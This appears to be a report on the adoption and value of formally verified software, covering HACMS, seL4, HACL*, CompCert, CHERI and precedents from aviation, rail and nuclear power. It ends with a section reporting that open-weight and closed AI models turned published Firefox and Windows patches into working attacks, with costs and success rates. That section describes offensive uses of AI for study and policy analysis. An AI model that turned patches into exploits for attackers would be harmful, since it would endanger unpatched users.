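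The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. The aircraft were a small quadcopter, which everyone on the programme could examine, and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. They developed their methods on the quadcopter, and people with access to Boeing's design then applied them to the helicopter.

Before anyone changed the software, a red team spent six weeks attacking the vehicles with full access to source code and documents. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team found serious flaws in all of them. The team could make the quadcopter ignore its operator in mid-flight, and could crash the operator's computer and then take control of the quadcopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) reports that the team could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere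 they chose.

The engineers then had three phases of 18 months each, and the red team attacked their work at the end of each phase. In the first, they rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in new languages that prevent memory errors, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the system was memory-safe, that it discarded any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that it eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, but could not disrupt the quadcopter wirelessly.

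The second phase was closer to ordinary engineering, where nobody can replace all of a vehicle's software. The engineers added an unverified camera program running on Linux and used the seL4 kernel to isolate it from the critical software. This time the red team also started from inside the vehicle, with administrator access to the Linux part. In six weeks the team could not break out of that part or disturb the flight. In one test it destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was in the air, but the quadcopter kept flying.

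In February 2017 the helicopter flew a routine mission near a Boeing site in Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer during the flight. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

### What the HACMS proofs covered

Much of the software on these vehicles had no proof of correctness, so the design restricted which parts could communicate. On the quadcopter's mission computer, a program could use memory or send a message only if it held a capability, a permission that seL4 manages and checks. The Linux part, which held the camera and WiFi software, could exchange messages only with a small encryption component. Only that component could pass messages towards the flight computer, and it forwarded only commands it could authenticate. An attacker who took over the camera could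 send invalid messages to the encryption component but could not steer the quadcopter.

The argument relies on a proof that seL4 enforces these permissions and assumes that the encryption component works correctly. The permissions also have to be right. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so the researchers built tools that generate the settings from a description of the design and prove that the settings match the description. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal verification, used these tools to do most of the work on the helicopter.

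The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded radio jamming. They also did not cover leaks through timing.

The red team's own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is less flattering than DARPA's accounts. It credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many kinds of attack, but lists weaknesses that remained at the end:

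- An air vehicle broke the rule that should have kept it inside a set area, because the specification did not match what its designers wanted.
- Attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had used a poor model of how well it could slow down.
- Communications still had vulnerabilities, since DARPA had left many aspects of their security out of the programme.
- People without expert knowledge could misunderstand what a verification tool guaranteed and build an insecure system with it.

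During the programme the red team also found a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. A recorded command is well formed and has valid credentials, so a rule that discards only unauthorised messages would let it through.

DARPA (2025) tells the defence industry that proving software does only what it is supposed to "implies someone cannot hack it". The specifications for at least two vehicles in its HACMS programme were too weak to support that claim.

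### What a red-team exercise can prove

When a red team fails to break into a system, the estimated chance that the system has a serious flaw falls, and it falls further if the team is more skilled. Suppose experts initially put the chance of an exploitable flaw at 50%, and the team would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the team would find the flaw only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 38%.

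The HACMS red team had shown its ability by hacking into every original vehicle, but any flaws left after the rewrite were probably harder to find. The result also applies only to attackers with similar skills and time, and a red team working today could run AI agents around the clock.

It is even harder to tell how much the proofs contributed, because the engineers changed the quadcopter's processor, operating system, programming languages and rules for accepting commands all at once. The original quadcopter had no security, so checking who had sent each command might have been enough to stop the first hijacking. The second phase is better evidence that the proofs helped, because the attackers were already inside the computer and seL4's proven isolation was the main barrier between them and the flight controls.

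### From demonstration to military use

HACMS had less effect on what the Pentagon buys. In the last phase, its researchers studied how their methods might help with small ground robots, self-driving kits for trucks, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, but only some produced a working demonstration. DARPA then chose a team led by the aerospace company Rockwell Collins to apply the methods to more platforms (Daigle 2017, *Rockwell Collins and HACMS team to secure DARPA platforms from cyberattacks*). Congress also directed the Defense Department to study the methods, according to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*.

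Fisher and colleagues hoped that the armed forces would start requiring proofs in their contracts. Companies would then learn the methods to win military work, and could reuse them for insulin pumps and pacemakers. But in 2025, eight years after HACMS, DARPA was still offering companies money to try the methods. Supply Chain Connect's *DARPA Rolls Out New Software Systems Accelerator Program* also describes experiments with the Army, the Navy and NASA to find out how much time, money and expertise adoption takes. A buyer would want those figures before requiring proofs in a contract.

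### seL4 and the end of Australian support

seL4, the kernel that protected the helicopter, came from Australian public research. A team at NICTA, a government-funded research centre, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) completed the main proof in 2009. In 2015 NICTA became part of Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO. By 2020 developers were using seL4 in defence systems and in autonomous air and ground vehicles, according to CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation*. The kernel's developers created the foundation so that its funding and direction would not depend on one institution.

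The following year CSIRO disbanded the team. Its spokesperson called formal methods a mature area that was "now well supported outside the organisation", according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. InnovationAus reports that the restructuring cut 70 positions and that staff heard the group no longer fitted a strategy built around AI. It also reports that CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, told the Senate the agency did not believe the team could build an Australian company around the technology.

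Gernot Heiser, the team's founder, disputed the claim of maturity in his blog post *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (microkerneldude, 2021). Nobody had yet verified seL4 for multicore processors. The kernel could not prevent leaks through timing, and CSIRO had returned money from the US Air Force that was helping to pay for work on that problem. The team also had no proofs that a complete system built on seL4 would meet its deadlines. Heiser had an obvious interest in saving his team, but these were specific technical gaps.

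Within two weeks, UNSW provided enough money to fund the team until the end of the year. This kept most of the team together, which InnovationAus describes as more than a dozen people at CSIRO and a similar number at the university. They were back at UNSW by July, and a grant from the Australian Research Council paid for proofs on RISC-V, an open processor design, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group's website. In November the Swiss company Neutrality signed an agreement with the group to develop secure communications for humanitarian organisations, and iTnews later reported a collaboration with a research centre in the United Arab Emirates to use seL4 on smartphones and drones.

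The rescue worked, but Heiser wrote in *Dishonest and Contradictory* (microkerneldude, 2021) that he had spent six months working mostly 60-hour weeks to undo the damage. If the university had said no, the people who understood the proofs might have scattered, and DARPA's contractors would have lost their main source of help with a kernel they relied on.

Marshall's test was also a poor one for this kind of research. Anyone can use seL4 without paying, so much of its value to users doesn't show up in the accounts of Australian companies. A public funder that judges verified software by the local start-ups it produces will tend to stop funding the components that are most widely used.

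### Verified cryptography in Firefox, Linux and Python

HACL* is a library of verified cryptographic algorithms, developed mainly at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, with Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Microsoft and European research grants both funded the work, so it is a mixed case of public funding. The researchers write the algorithms in F*, prove that they are memory-safe and match their mathematical definitions, then translate them into ordinary C. They also prove that secret keys never affect which instructions a program runs or which memory it reads, which rules out some timing attacks.

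In 2017 Firefox began using HACL*'s version of Curve25519, an algorithm browsers use to agree on encryption keys. The new code replaced the old within Mozilla's existing library, and Mozilla found it about 20% faster on 64-bit computers. HACL* code later went into WireGuard in the Linux kernel. Python's developers began to adopt it after a researcher found a memory error in their implementation of the hash function SHA-3. By 2025 HACL* supplied all of Python's standard hash functions, and programs that call those functions did not have to change.

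HACL* was part of Project Everest, which set out in 2016 to build a verified replacement for all the programs behind secure web connections. Nobody has replaced them all, but several of the project's verified parts have been adopted. Microsoft, for example, used an Everest tool that generates code for reading messages to protect Hyper-V, the software that separates customers' virtual machines in its cloud.

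The most ambitious part of Everest, miTLS, did worst. It is a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and researchers at Inria and Microsoft had been developing it since before Everest began. TLS has many versions, options and extensions, and server owners expect a library to support the ones their customers use. Early versions of miTLS were slower than mainstream libraries and needed Microsoft's .NET software to run. To use miTLS, an organisation had to replace its whole TLS library rather than a single function, and hardly any did.

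miTLS would have disappointed a funder who wanted it to protect servers directly, but the work helped researchers find serious flaws in the TLS protocol and in popular implementations, including those exploited by the FREAK attack of 2015. The researchers also contributed to the design of the next version, TLS 1.3, which almost every internet user now relies on. Counting installations of miTLS would miss these benefits.

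### CompCert's industrial users

The verified C compiler CompCert also came from Inria. A German company, AbsInt, sells it to industry, so paying customers help keep it up to date. MTU, a German engine maker, has used it for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power stations.

Fisher and colleagues report that programs compiled with CompCert run 12% slower than those compiled with the common compiler GCC at a normal optimisation level. But Bernardi and colleagues cite a case in which CompCert improved the worst-case execution time of some of Airbus' software, the longest the code can take to finish, by 12%.

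These results are consistent because companies that write flight software often turn off most of a compiler's optimisations, so that engineers can trace each machine instruction back to the source code and check it. CompCert's proof gives them a reason to trust an optimised program, and CompCert's code runs about twice as fast as code from GCC with no optimisation. The proof therefore offers Airbus speed as well as safety. The Airbus figure was measured on some of the company's software, though, and does not show how many aircraft fly with code compiled by CompCert.

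### Digital Security by Design

Britain's largest earlier attempt to prevent software flaws by design was a hardware programme, Digital Security by Design, which ran from 2019 to 2025 with £70m of public money and a promised £117m from industry. It built on CHERI, a processor design that the University of Cambridge and the American institute SRI International had developed with DARPA funding since 2010.

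On an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number that gives a place in memory. CHERI attaches limits to it. If the pointer to the 64-byte buffer in the copying example carried those limits, the processor would stop the program at the faulty write to position 64, even if nobody had fixed the code or proved anything about it. Researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh proved a central property of Morello, the programme's prototype from the chip designer Arm: software cannot give itself access to more memory than it has received. The proof covers the instruction set's specification, not the manufactured chip.

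Existing software needs few changes to run on CHERI. In a Cambridge study, one engineer adapted about six million lines of desktop software in three months, changing about 1,600 of them (0.026%). Microsoft's security team estimated that the design would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to it in 2019. The team based that estimate on a review of past flaws, which is weaker evidence than testing attacks on a working system.

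Companies have still been slow to adopt CHERI. Arm made its Morello boards only for research, and no large maker of phone or server processors had adopted the design by the time the £70m programme ended. Smaller firms such as Codasip and SCI Semiconductor have designed CHERI processors for embedded devices. A chipmaker has to spend heavily years before customers can buy anything, and customers have little reason to ask for a chip that their suppliers don't yet support. Adopting CHERI is therefore a much larger risk than replacing one function in Python.

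### Amazon's use of verification

Amazon is the main private-sector comparison. Since 2011 its cloud engineers have used a formal language called TLA+ to check the designs of services such as DynamoDB before writing the code. Amazon staff quoted by Bernardi and colleagues say that formal methods caught bugs that testing missed and let cautious engineers try bolder optimisations.

To get engineers at Amazon to use the method, an early enthusiast gave a tutorial in which he avoided the words "formal methods" and said "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" instead, according to Fisher and colleagues.

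Amazon later began proving that working code was correct. It replaced the program that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud with a version it had proved correct. The program runs about a billion times a second. Amazon also says a verified rewrite of the RSA encryption method produces digital signatures 33% to 94% faster on its own chips, depending on the key size.

Amazon has advantages that a government programme lacks. It has a direct financial incentive to keep its services from failing, it can install a new component without persuading anyone outside the company, and the engineers who wrote a proof can stay to maintain it. But its success also rests partly on public funding, because it uses tools such as the cvc5 solver, which university researchers built partly with public grants. Public money for such tools may therefore have produced more verified software than a list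 of government projects would show.

### What separated adoption from neglect

The table compares five of these products on the features that seem to have mattered.

| | Scale | Fit with existing systems | Speed | Committed user | Money for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Separate small algorithms | Replaces functions inside existing libraries | Often equal or faster | Mozilla, then others | Research groups and users' own engineers |
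| CompCert | One compiler | Accepts most ordinary C | Slower than the best, faster than unoptimised code | Makers of safety-critical systems | Commercial licences |
| seL4 | About 10,000 lines | New interface, but can run Linux inside it | Close to the fastest kernels | DARPA and its contractors | Foundation, grants and contracts |
| miTLS | A whole protocol | Users must change their TLS library | Slower in early versions | Almost none outside research | Research grants |
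| Morello | A processor | Software needs few changes, but users need new chips | Research prototype | No large chipmaker | Public programme ended in 2025 |

Users who measure speed seem to adopt verified software only if it is fast enough. In the seL4 team's standard test of how quickly two programs exchange a message, the kernel took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a related unverified kernel. That 10% difference was small enough for users to accept. Fisher and colleagues list other verified systems with larger slowdowns, including a web browser with a 24% overhead. They argue that verified code is not inherently slow, but that each optimization needs its own proof, so researchers stop when performance is good enough. AI-written proofs could let them optimize further.

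Fitting into existing systems mattered even more. Mozilla could install HACL*'s code without asking Firefox's users to do anything, while each potential user of miTLS had to take a risk. Once an organisation commits to using the code, it helps find features that the researchers overlooked and gives the next organisation some confidence.

A component that depends on one customer or funder is in a weak position, however good its proof is, because that support can disappear. When Heiser defended his team in 2021, he quoted the self-driving company Ghost Locomotion, which planned to use formal methods in millions of cars but closed in 2024.

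### How good the evidence is

These five cases are not a random sample, and success is easy to explain afterwards. People remember HACL* and seL4 because they worked. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues listed eight verified systems they thought worth describing, and all but seL4 and CompCert were research prototypes. Projects that nobody thought worth listing presumably did worse.

Most accounts also come from people with a stake in the outcome. Fisher set up and managed HACMS, and Klein and his co-authors built seL4. Draper worked under contract to HACMS, but it was hired to find faults, so its report is the most useful of the three.

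*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a tool for finding and ruling out software bugs, on which public funders have spent at least £9.3m and €4.98m. The paper lists 43 awards, a spin-off company and a deployment at the defence company Lockheed Martin. It also discloses that one author leads the tool's development and co-founded the spin-off, and that the tool's own team wrote or maintains 24% of the sources. The awards come from independent competitions, so they are good evidence that the tool works well on test problems, but they don't measure the losses it has prevented.

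Such estimates are scarce because, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, a failure that engineers prevent by correcting a bug leaves almost nothing to measure. They therefore collect industrial success stories, which show that verification can be worthwhile but not how often it is.

Funders would learn much more from a controlled trial. Two teams could receive the same component and budget. One would verify the component, and the other would use fuzzing, a memory-safe language and expert review. The same red team would then attack both results without knowing which was which. DARPA's accelerator offers red-team tests before and after each company's changes. These will measure improvement, but without a second team they will not show whether cheaper methods could have achieved as much. ARIA's programme has no comparison team either. Adding one to a single project would cost perhaps £3m, at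 the rate ARIA pays its blue teams.

### What a funder could expect for the money

Two of the eight systems (25%) on Fisher and colleagues' list had real users in 2017. Long-run adoption may be higher, because adoption takes years and ARIA selects teams partly on their plans for finding users. A rough estimate of 25% to 50% seems reasonable for the long run.

If each of ARIA's three to six blue teams produces one component, the £20m would buy between 0.75 and 3 components that people use, at about £7m to £27m each. Cheaper proofs may let each team verify more code, but they will not necessarily raise the share of it that people use.

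At the top of that range, a component used for ten years would have to prevent £2.7m of losses a year to repay the public money, excluding upkeep. That would be easy for Python's hash functions but hard for software that only a few organisations install. Most of the return is therefore likely to come from one or two projects, and the others may produce little beyond tools, trained people and better specifications.

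There is strong evidence that a skilled team can make a small component resist attacks on the properties the team has specified. There is moderate evidence that people will regularly use at least one component from a programme of this size. The evidence for any estimate of savings in pounds is weak, because nobody has measured what the earlier programmes saved.

Funders can make it more likely that verified software gets used, and fairly cheaply. They could require a named user, such as the maintainers of a popular library, to agree on the interface and the acceptable loss of speed before work on the proof begins. They could also reserve some money for maintenance. Out of £20m, £2m would pay two engineers £200,000 a year each for five years to maintain the components people had adopted.

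## Precedents from aviation, rail, nuclear power and secure procurement

A government can also get software verified by refusing to approve or buy unverified software. Rail, aviation and nuclear authorities have used this power for decades, and the US military tried it for computer security in the 1980s. Their requirements applied to the software that had to be safe, whereas a restriction on AI applies to the models that create the danger. These cases are therefore most useful for judging a legal or contractual duty to verify, an option often left out of the AI debate.

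### The Paris Métro's Line 14

Line 14, a driverless metro line, opened in Paris in October 1998. Its operator, the state-owned RATP, wanted proof that the safety-critical software was correct. The engineers used the B method, in which programmers prove a program correct as they build it. They start with an abstract description of what the program must achieve, then add detail in steps until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. Each step produces proof obligations, statements that must be true for the detailed version to do what the abstract one requires.

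Suppose that in the abstract version, the train must brake whenever its true speed exceeds a limit L. The detailed version brakes when the measured speed exceeds L, but the sensor can read up to 2 km/h too low. The sensor might then read L − 1 when the train is travelling at L + 1, and the train would fail to brake, so the proof obligation is false. The engineers can prove the obligation if they change the rule to brake when the measured speed exceeds L − 2.

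Line 14's software took more than 110,000 lines of B and about 27,800 proofs. The B code was translated into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that nobody found a bug after the proofs were complete, either in testing or in more than 20 years of operation. They work for ClearSy, which develops the main B tool and would benefit if the method had a good reputation. Their claim also covers only the software written in B, and a typical automatic pilot has about the same amount of handwritten code for functions that don't affect safety.

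The project also gives reason to doubt that the effort of proof must grow with the square of a program's size. The formula based on the seL4 kernel would predict about 1,500 person-years for 86,000 lines, which is hard to believe for one metro line. Figures for the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport, in ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms*, also suggest slower growth. One of the shuttle's two programs has 3.7 times as much safety-critical Ada as the other and needed 4.8 times as many proofs, whereas squared growth would mean nearly 14 times as many. The number of proofs doesn't measure effort directly, but the B method does divide a program into small parts. A typical automatic pilot has 213 of them, averaging about 210 lines, and the tool proves 83% of its 23,000 proof obligations automatically. These programs also run in a fixed cycle without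 parallel threads, which removes one of the hardest problems in verification.

Alstom now uses B for a train-control system installed on more than 100 metro lines. Even so, Lecomte and colleagues write that companies seldom want formal methods for their own sake. In their experience, companies adopt them if a standard or a customer requires it, or if they make a task at least ten times faster. RATP was one customer that required them. Railways now use formal tools to check track data because the tools are faster. People used to spend more than six months checking 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, and a computer does it in minutes once someone has formalised the rules.

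Subsidies played a secondary role, improving tools for an industry that already had customers for proofs. European research projects helped develop Event-B, which extends the method to whole systems, and a French public investment bank helped pay for a later rail safety platform, according to *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020).

### Replacing tests with proofs in aviation

Aircraft makers must show regulators that their software is safe, normally by following a standard called DO-178C. The standard sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause. At Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with three conditions, this takes at least four tests out of the eight possible combinations. These tests check the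 logic thoroughly, but they do not cover every value that a speed or an angle could have.

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The developer must show that the proof method is sound, justify its assumptions, and check that all the code in the program traces to a requirement. Developers must still run some tests on the real hardware to check the compiler and the processor.

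Airbus had begun using formal verification before the supplement existed. For some of the A380's flight software, its engineers used a tool called Caveat to replace tests of individual functions with proofs. They also used an analyser called Astrée to show that flight-control code could not fail through errors such as division by zero. Airbus had similar commercial reasons for its interest in CompCert, a verified compiler that made some of its software faster.

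DO-333 permits proofs but does not require them, so a manufacturer will use them only where they save money or improve performance. Nearly a decade after DO-333 appeared, Lecomte and colleagues found that formal methods had spread less beyond railways than they had hoped. But permitting proofs costs a government almost nothing, and the permission would become more valuable if AI made proofs cheaper to write. Without it, a company that proved its software correct would still have to pay for the tests the proofs made redundant.

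### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. On each flight, a single faulty sensor reported a dangerously high angle, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down as the pilots pulled it back up.

Boeing's original MCAS software for the 737 MAX did what its requirements specified, so proving that it met them would not have made the aircraft safer. Boeing had relied on one sensor and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly. The later version compares two sensors and activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. The AI-written FrodoKEM code had the same kind of fault as the original MCAS.

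A formal analysis of the whole system might have helped more than a proof of the code. Engineers used Event-B for such an analysis of New York's subway line 7, setting out the argument for the system's safety, including its assumptions about equipment and operating procedures. Similar work on MCAS would have required somebody to write down that safety depended on one sensor or on a fast response from the pilots, though a reviewer might still not have objected.

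The case also bears on who should check a specification. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. It grounded the aircraft for 20 months, but only after the second crash.

### Darlington's shutdown software

The four reactors at Ontario Hydro's Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, each have two independent shutdown systems (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994). One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid that stops the reaction. In 1982 Ontario Hydro decided to let software alone determine when to trigger them, which nobody had done in Canada before.

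By 1987 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, doubted that the software was good enough. Ontario Hydro had already written and extensively tested about 20,000 lines, but the two sides had no agreed standard for judging them. The regulator turned to the computer scientist David Parnas, who proposed a comparison in three parts:

1. One team turned the requirements into tables that gave the correct output for each set of conditions.
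2. A separate team made similar tables from the code, leaving out the program's intermediate steps.
3. Another team compared the two sets and investigated every difference.

People did nearly all of this work by hand, without the proof checker that formal verification now normally involves. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* describes a routine with 34 executable lines that needed about 21 pages of tables. The full set filled 24 binders.

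Kelly, who worked on the project, puts the cost of the comparison at about $18m. He estimates that interest on the money borrowed to build the station came to about $1.8m a day, so ten days' delay cost as much in interest as the comparison did. The station also earned nothing until it could operate. These figures are rough, and they cover the full station although its reactors did not all start at once. They still show why the company agreed, "reluctantly" in Kelly's word, to a method nobody had tried at this scale.

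The regulator granted a conditional licence in 1990. It was satisfied that the software was safe, but allowed no changes to it and ordered a redesign that would be easier to maintain. In *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) call the delay in getting approval "extremely costly".

Kelly thinks the company spent more than $30m without making the station any safer. The comparison left out the compiler, the timing and the operating system's kernel, and in his view it concentrated on meeting requirements instead of objectives. That criticism would apply equally to MCAS. But the regulator also gained a reason to trust software it had not trusted before, a benefit Kelly leaves out.

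Lawford and Wassyng complain that people cite the original cost at Darlington to dismiss the method. For the redesign, engineers wrote precise requirements first and checked the design against them before checking the code. The regulator then chose one "slice" of the finished system to examine in detail, so that nobody could prepare for it. Much of the original expense therefore came from deciding what counted as proof only after the software was finished.

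### The Orange Book and the VAX security kernel

In the 1970s the US military wanted computers that could hold secret files and also serve users who were not cleared to read them. Its test teams broke into every existing system they attacked. The Department of Defense responded in 1983 with the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading commercial products. The grades ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

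An A1 product needed a formal proof that its design met a mathematical model of security. The usual model included a rule that nobody could read a file classified above their clearance. The proof did not have to cover the code. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, cite an estimate that fewer than 200 people could verify code with the tools of the time, at two to six lines a day each. At four lines a day, verifying a 50,000-line kernel would have taken about 57 person-years.

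Experts disagreed about whether a proof of the design was worth having. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, called such a proof a "travesty of mathematical proof" because the program might not follow the design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that finding flaws in designs brought the quickest benefit. Both points remain valid, and DeepMind's Signal project had to deal with them.

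Few companies tried for the top grade, A1. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including some of new versions of the same product. Four were at A1, while 60 were at C2 or B1. The first A1 system, Honeywell's SCOMP, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even.

The best-known failure was a security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation developed for its VAX computers. It ran several virtual machines on one computer, kept them apart, and let customers keep using their existing operating systems and applications. It did well in tests at customers' sites, and its developers were confident that it would earn an A1 rating. In 1990 Digital cancelled it. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, and MacKenzie and Pottinger give several reasons:

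- **Delay.** Digital conceived the project in 1981 and began full field tests in late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer models, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations.
- **Cost.** Digital had left out support for Ethernet networks to save time. Adding it and moving to newer hardware would have cost more than the company expected to earn back.
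- **A small market.** Government buyers asked for high security, then often waived the requirement when a cheaper and more modern product was available. Most commercial customers did not want the military's system of classifications.
- **Export limits.** US controls on products at the top two grades would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies.

These problems reinforced each other, because high prices kept the number of customers small, and having few customers kept prices high. Suppose verification adds $20m to a product's cost. Each customer has to pay about $670,000 extra if there are 30 of them, but only about $670 if there are 30,000.

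Suppliers did meet a more modest requirement. Under a 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92", agencies that handled national security information had to use C2 products. Suppliers complied because the products they already sold were close to meeting C2, and agencies soon found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not passed. But Lipner notes that evaluated products later proved no harder to attack than others. Requiring companies to pass an evaluation can therefore change what they do without improving security much, if the evaluation measures the wrong things.

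Some of the research was put to use. LOCK, a system meant to exceed A1, reached a couple of dozen military sites, and a later firewall used its main method of controlling access, according to Cryptosmith's *LOCK*.

### The top grades of the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international scheme that replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s, has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Lecomte and colleagues note that a revision of the scheme raised the threshold for compulsory formal methods from above EAL5 to above the basic EAL6 grade. Even EAL7, like A1, requires a formal treatment of the design but not a proof of the finished code.

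The Orange Book tied strong assurance to a long list of security features, so only large and complicated systems could reach A1. Under the Common Criteria, a simple product can also qualify for a high level. Several smartcard chips have earned high ratings with the help of Event-B models, and data diodes are among the few products at EAL7. Buyers still have to read the details, because a high level shows how carefully evaluators checked the listed security claims, not how many threats those claims cover.

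The American branch of the scheme stopped broad evaluations of general-purpose operating systems in 2014 because it concluded that they didn't improve security enough to justify their cost. It replaced them with narrower tests of particular features. The top grades have therefore remained in use mainly for products that do one small job.

### How far the analogy holds

Train controllers and reactor shutdown systems are easier to regulate than most software. Canada requires nuclear plants to keep their safety systems separate from the systems that run the plant (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003). The shutdown software at the Darlington plant ran on dedicated computers and had a simple decision to make, whether or not to shut down the reactor. Few office networks have such a clear boundary, although the formally verified cores that Vitalik Buterin recommends would create one.

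The pace of change is a more serious difference. Darlington's first licence froze the software, but a web browser that nobody could change would soon have many known flaws. Neumann complained in the Orange Book era that suppliers were three or four versions ahead by the time an evaluation ended. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received its A1 rating only after five years of evaluation.

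AI could shorten part of that delay, because it can produce some proofs within hours and a proof checker can recheck them after each change. An evaluator would then need to review only changes to the specification and the trusted base. If the evaluator still had to review every document again, faster proofs would barely shorten the wait.

A regulator also needs someone it can hold responsible. Ontario Hydro needed a licence and Boeing needed a certificate, but nobody needs a licence to publish an open-source library, and a volunteer legally required to verify one might stop maintaining it. Requiring the companies that sell products containing the library to verify it would be more practical, but each might again wait for another to pay for the proof.

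Unlike accidents, attackers adapt to defences. If two shutdown systems each fail in one of every 1,000 emergencies, and their failures are independent, both will fail in one emergency in a million. But an attacker who knows a flaw in each can trigger both on purpose, so the failures are no longer independent. Similarly, Line 14's record is good evidence that its software handles the situations trains meet in service, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand an intruder.

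A proof that covers every input is worth more against attackers than against accidents, as long as the specification describes what an attacker can do. Ordinary use might never produce the one length that broke the copying function, but an attacker would send it on the first attempt.

### Choosing between subsidy, restriction and a duty to verify

None of these cases shows that subsidy alone creates a market for verified software. By the late 1970s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was helping to fund at least four secure operating systems, but only SCOMP became an A1 product. DARPA's later HACMS programme also had difficulty changing what the military bought. Subsidy worked better in rail, where RATP and other operators already wanted the results. It also remains the most practical choice for shared open-source code, which has no single maker that a government could require to verify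 it.

The Darlington nuclear plant is the best precedent for restriction by licence. The regulator held back a valuable product until its owner produced, and paid for, evidence of safety. This supports licensing AI models more than a fixed pause, because a company can end a licensing delay by meeting the conditions. But the regulator and the owner struggled to agree on what counted as evidence, even for a program that only decided when to stop a reactor. Nobody has a specification for a safe general-purpose AI model comparable to the one for that program, and the duties in the EU's AI Act rely on evaluations, not proofs.

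The Orange Book's history also illustrates a risk of restricting AI. The US government applied export controls to the verification tools it had endorsed and to the most secure products. Stephen Walker, who had led the Pentagon's computer security work, complained that officials were stifling technology they should have promoted. A broad restriction on AI models could do similar harm if it kept the best tools for writing proofs from defenders.

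Most of the successes involved a duty to verify, or at least a customer who insisted on it. Britain once imposed such a duty through an interim defence standard that required formal methods for safety-critical software. Critics called its level of formality unrealistic, but *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes a project that met it with roughly 150 proofs about the specification and design and 9,000 about the code.

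A government could begin with its own purchases. It could announce, for example, that in three years it would buy remote-login software only if the supplier proved that nobody could open a session without valid credentials. The supplier would publish the specification, submit to a red-team test and deliver proofs that anyone could recheck. Independent experts would review the specification before the supplier began the proof, which would avoid Darlington's most expensive mistake.

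Officials would also have to refuse cheaper products that lacked the proof, which buyers in the 1980s often failed to do. They could refuse them only if at least one supplier was likely to produce the proof, so the duty should start with components as small as those engineers have already verified. If the rule covered whole operating systems in 2026, officials would probably end up granting waivers.

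## Whether slowing AI development would reduce cyber risk

If AI development slowed, attackers would gain fewer new abilities and defenders would have more time to repair software, but the AI tools that find flaws and write proofs would also improve more slowly. Whether a slowdown would reduce cyber risk overall depends mostly on which developers have to slow down, because attackers can use open-weight models from developers whom American or European rules may not reach.

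### What attackers can do with existing models

A halt to training would leave attackers with every model they can already use, including GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. The attacks cost about $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers publish the code of such fixes before users receive the update that contains them.

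Closed models can also turn patches into attacks. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from eight. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Working backwards from a patch to an attack used to require scarce specialists, which gave users some time to install the patch.

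Open-weight models still fail at some harder attacks. After the PHP flaws became public in October, a researcher at the security firm Hacktron gave several models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to an isolated server running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. According to Hacktron's *php2shell*, Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The open-weight GLM-5.3 ran the attack locally but had not broken into the remote server after more than 20 hours. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never completed the first step.

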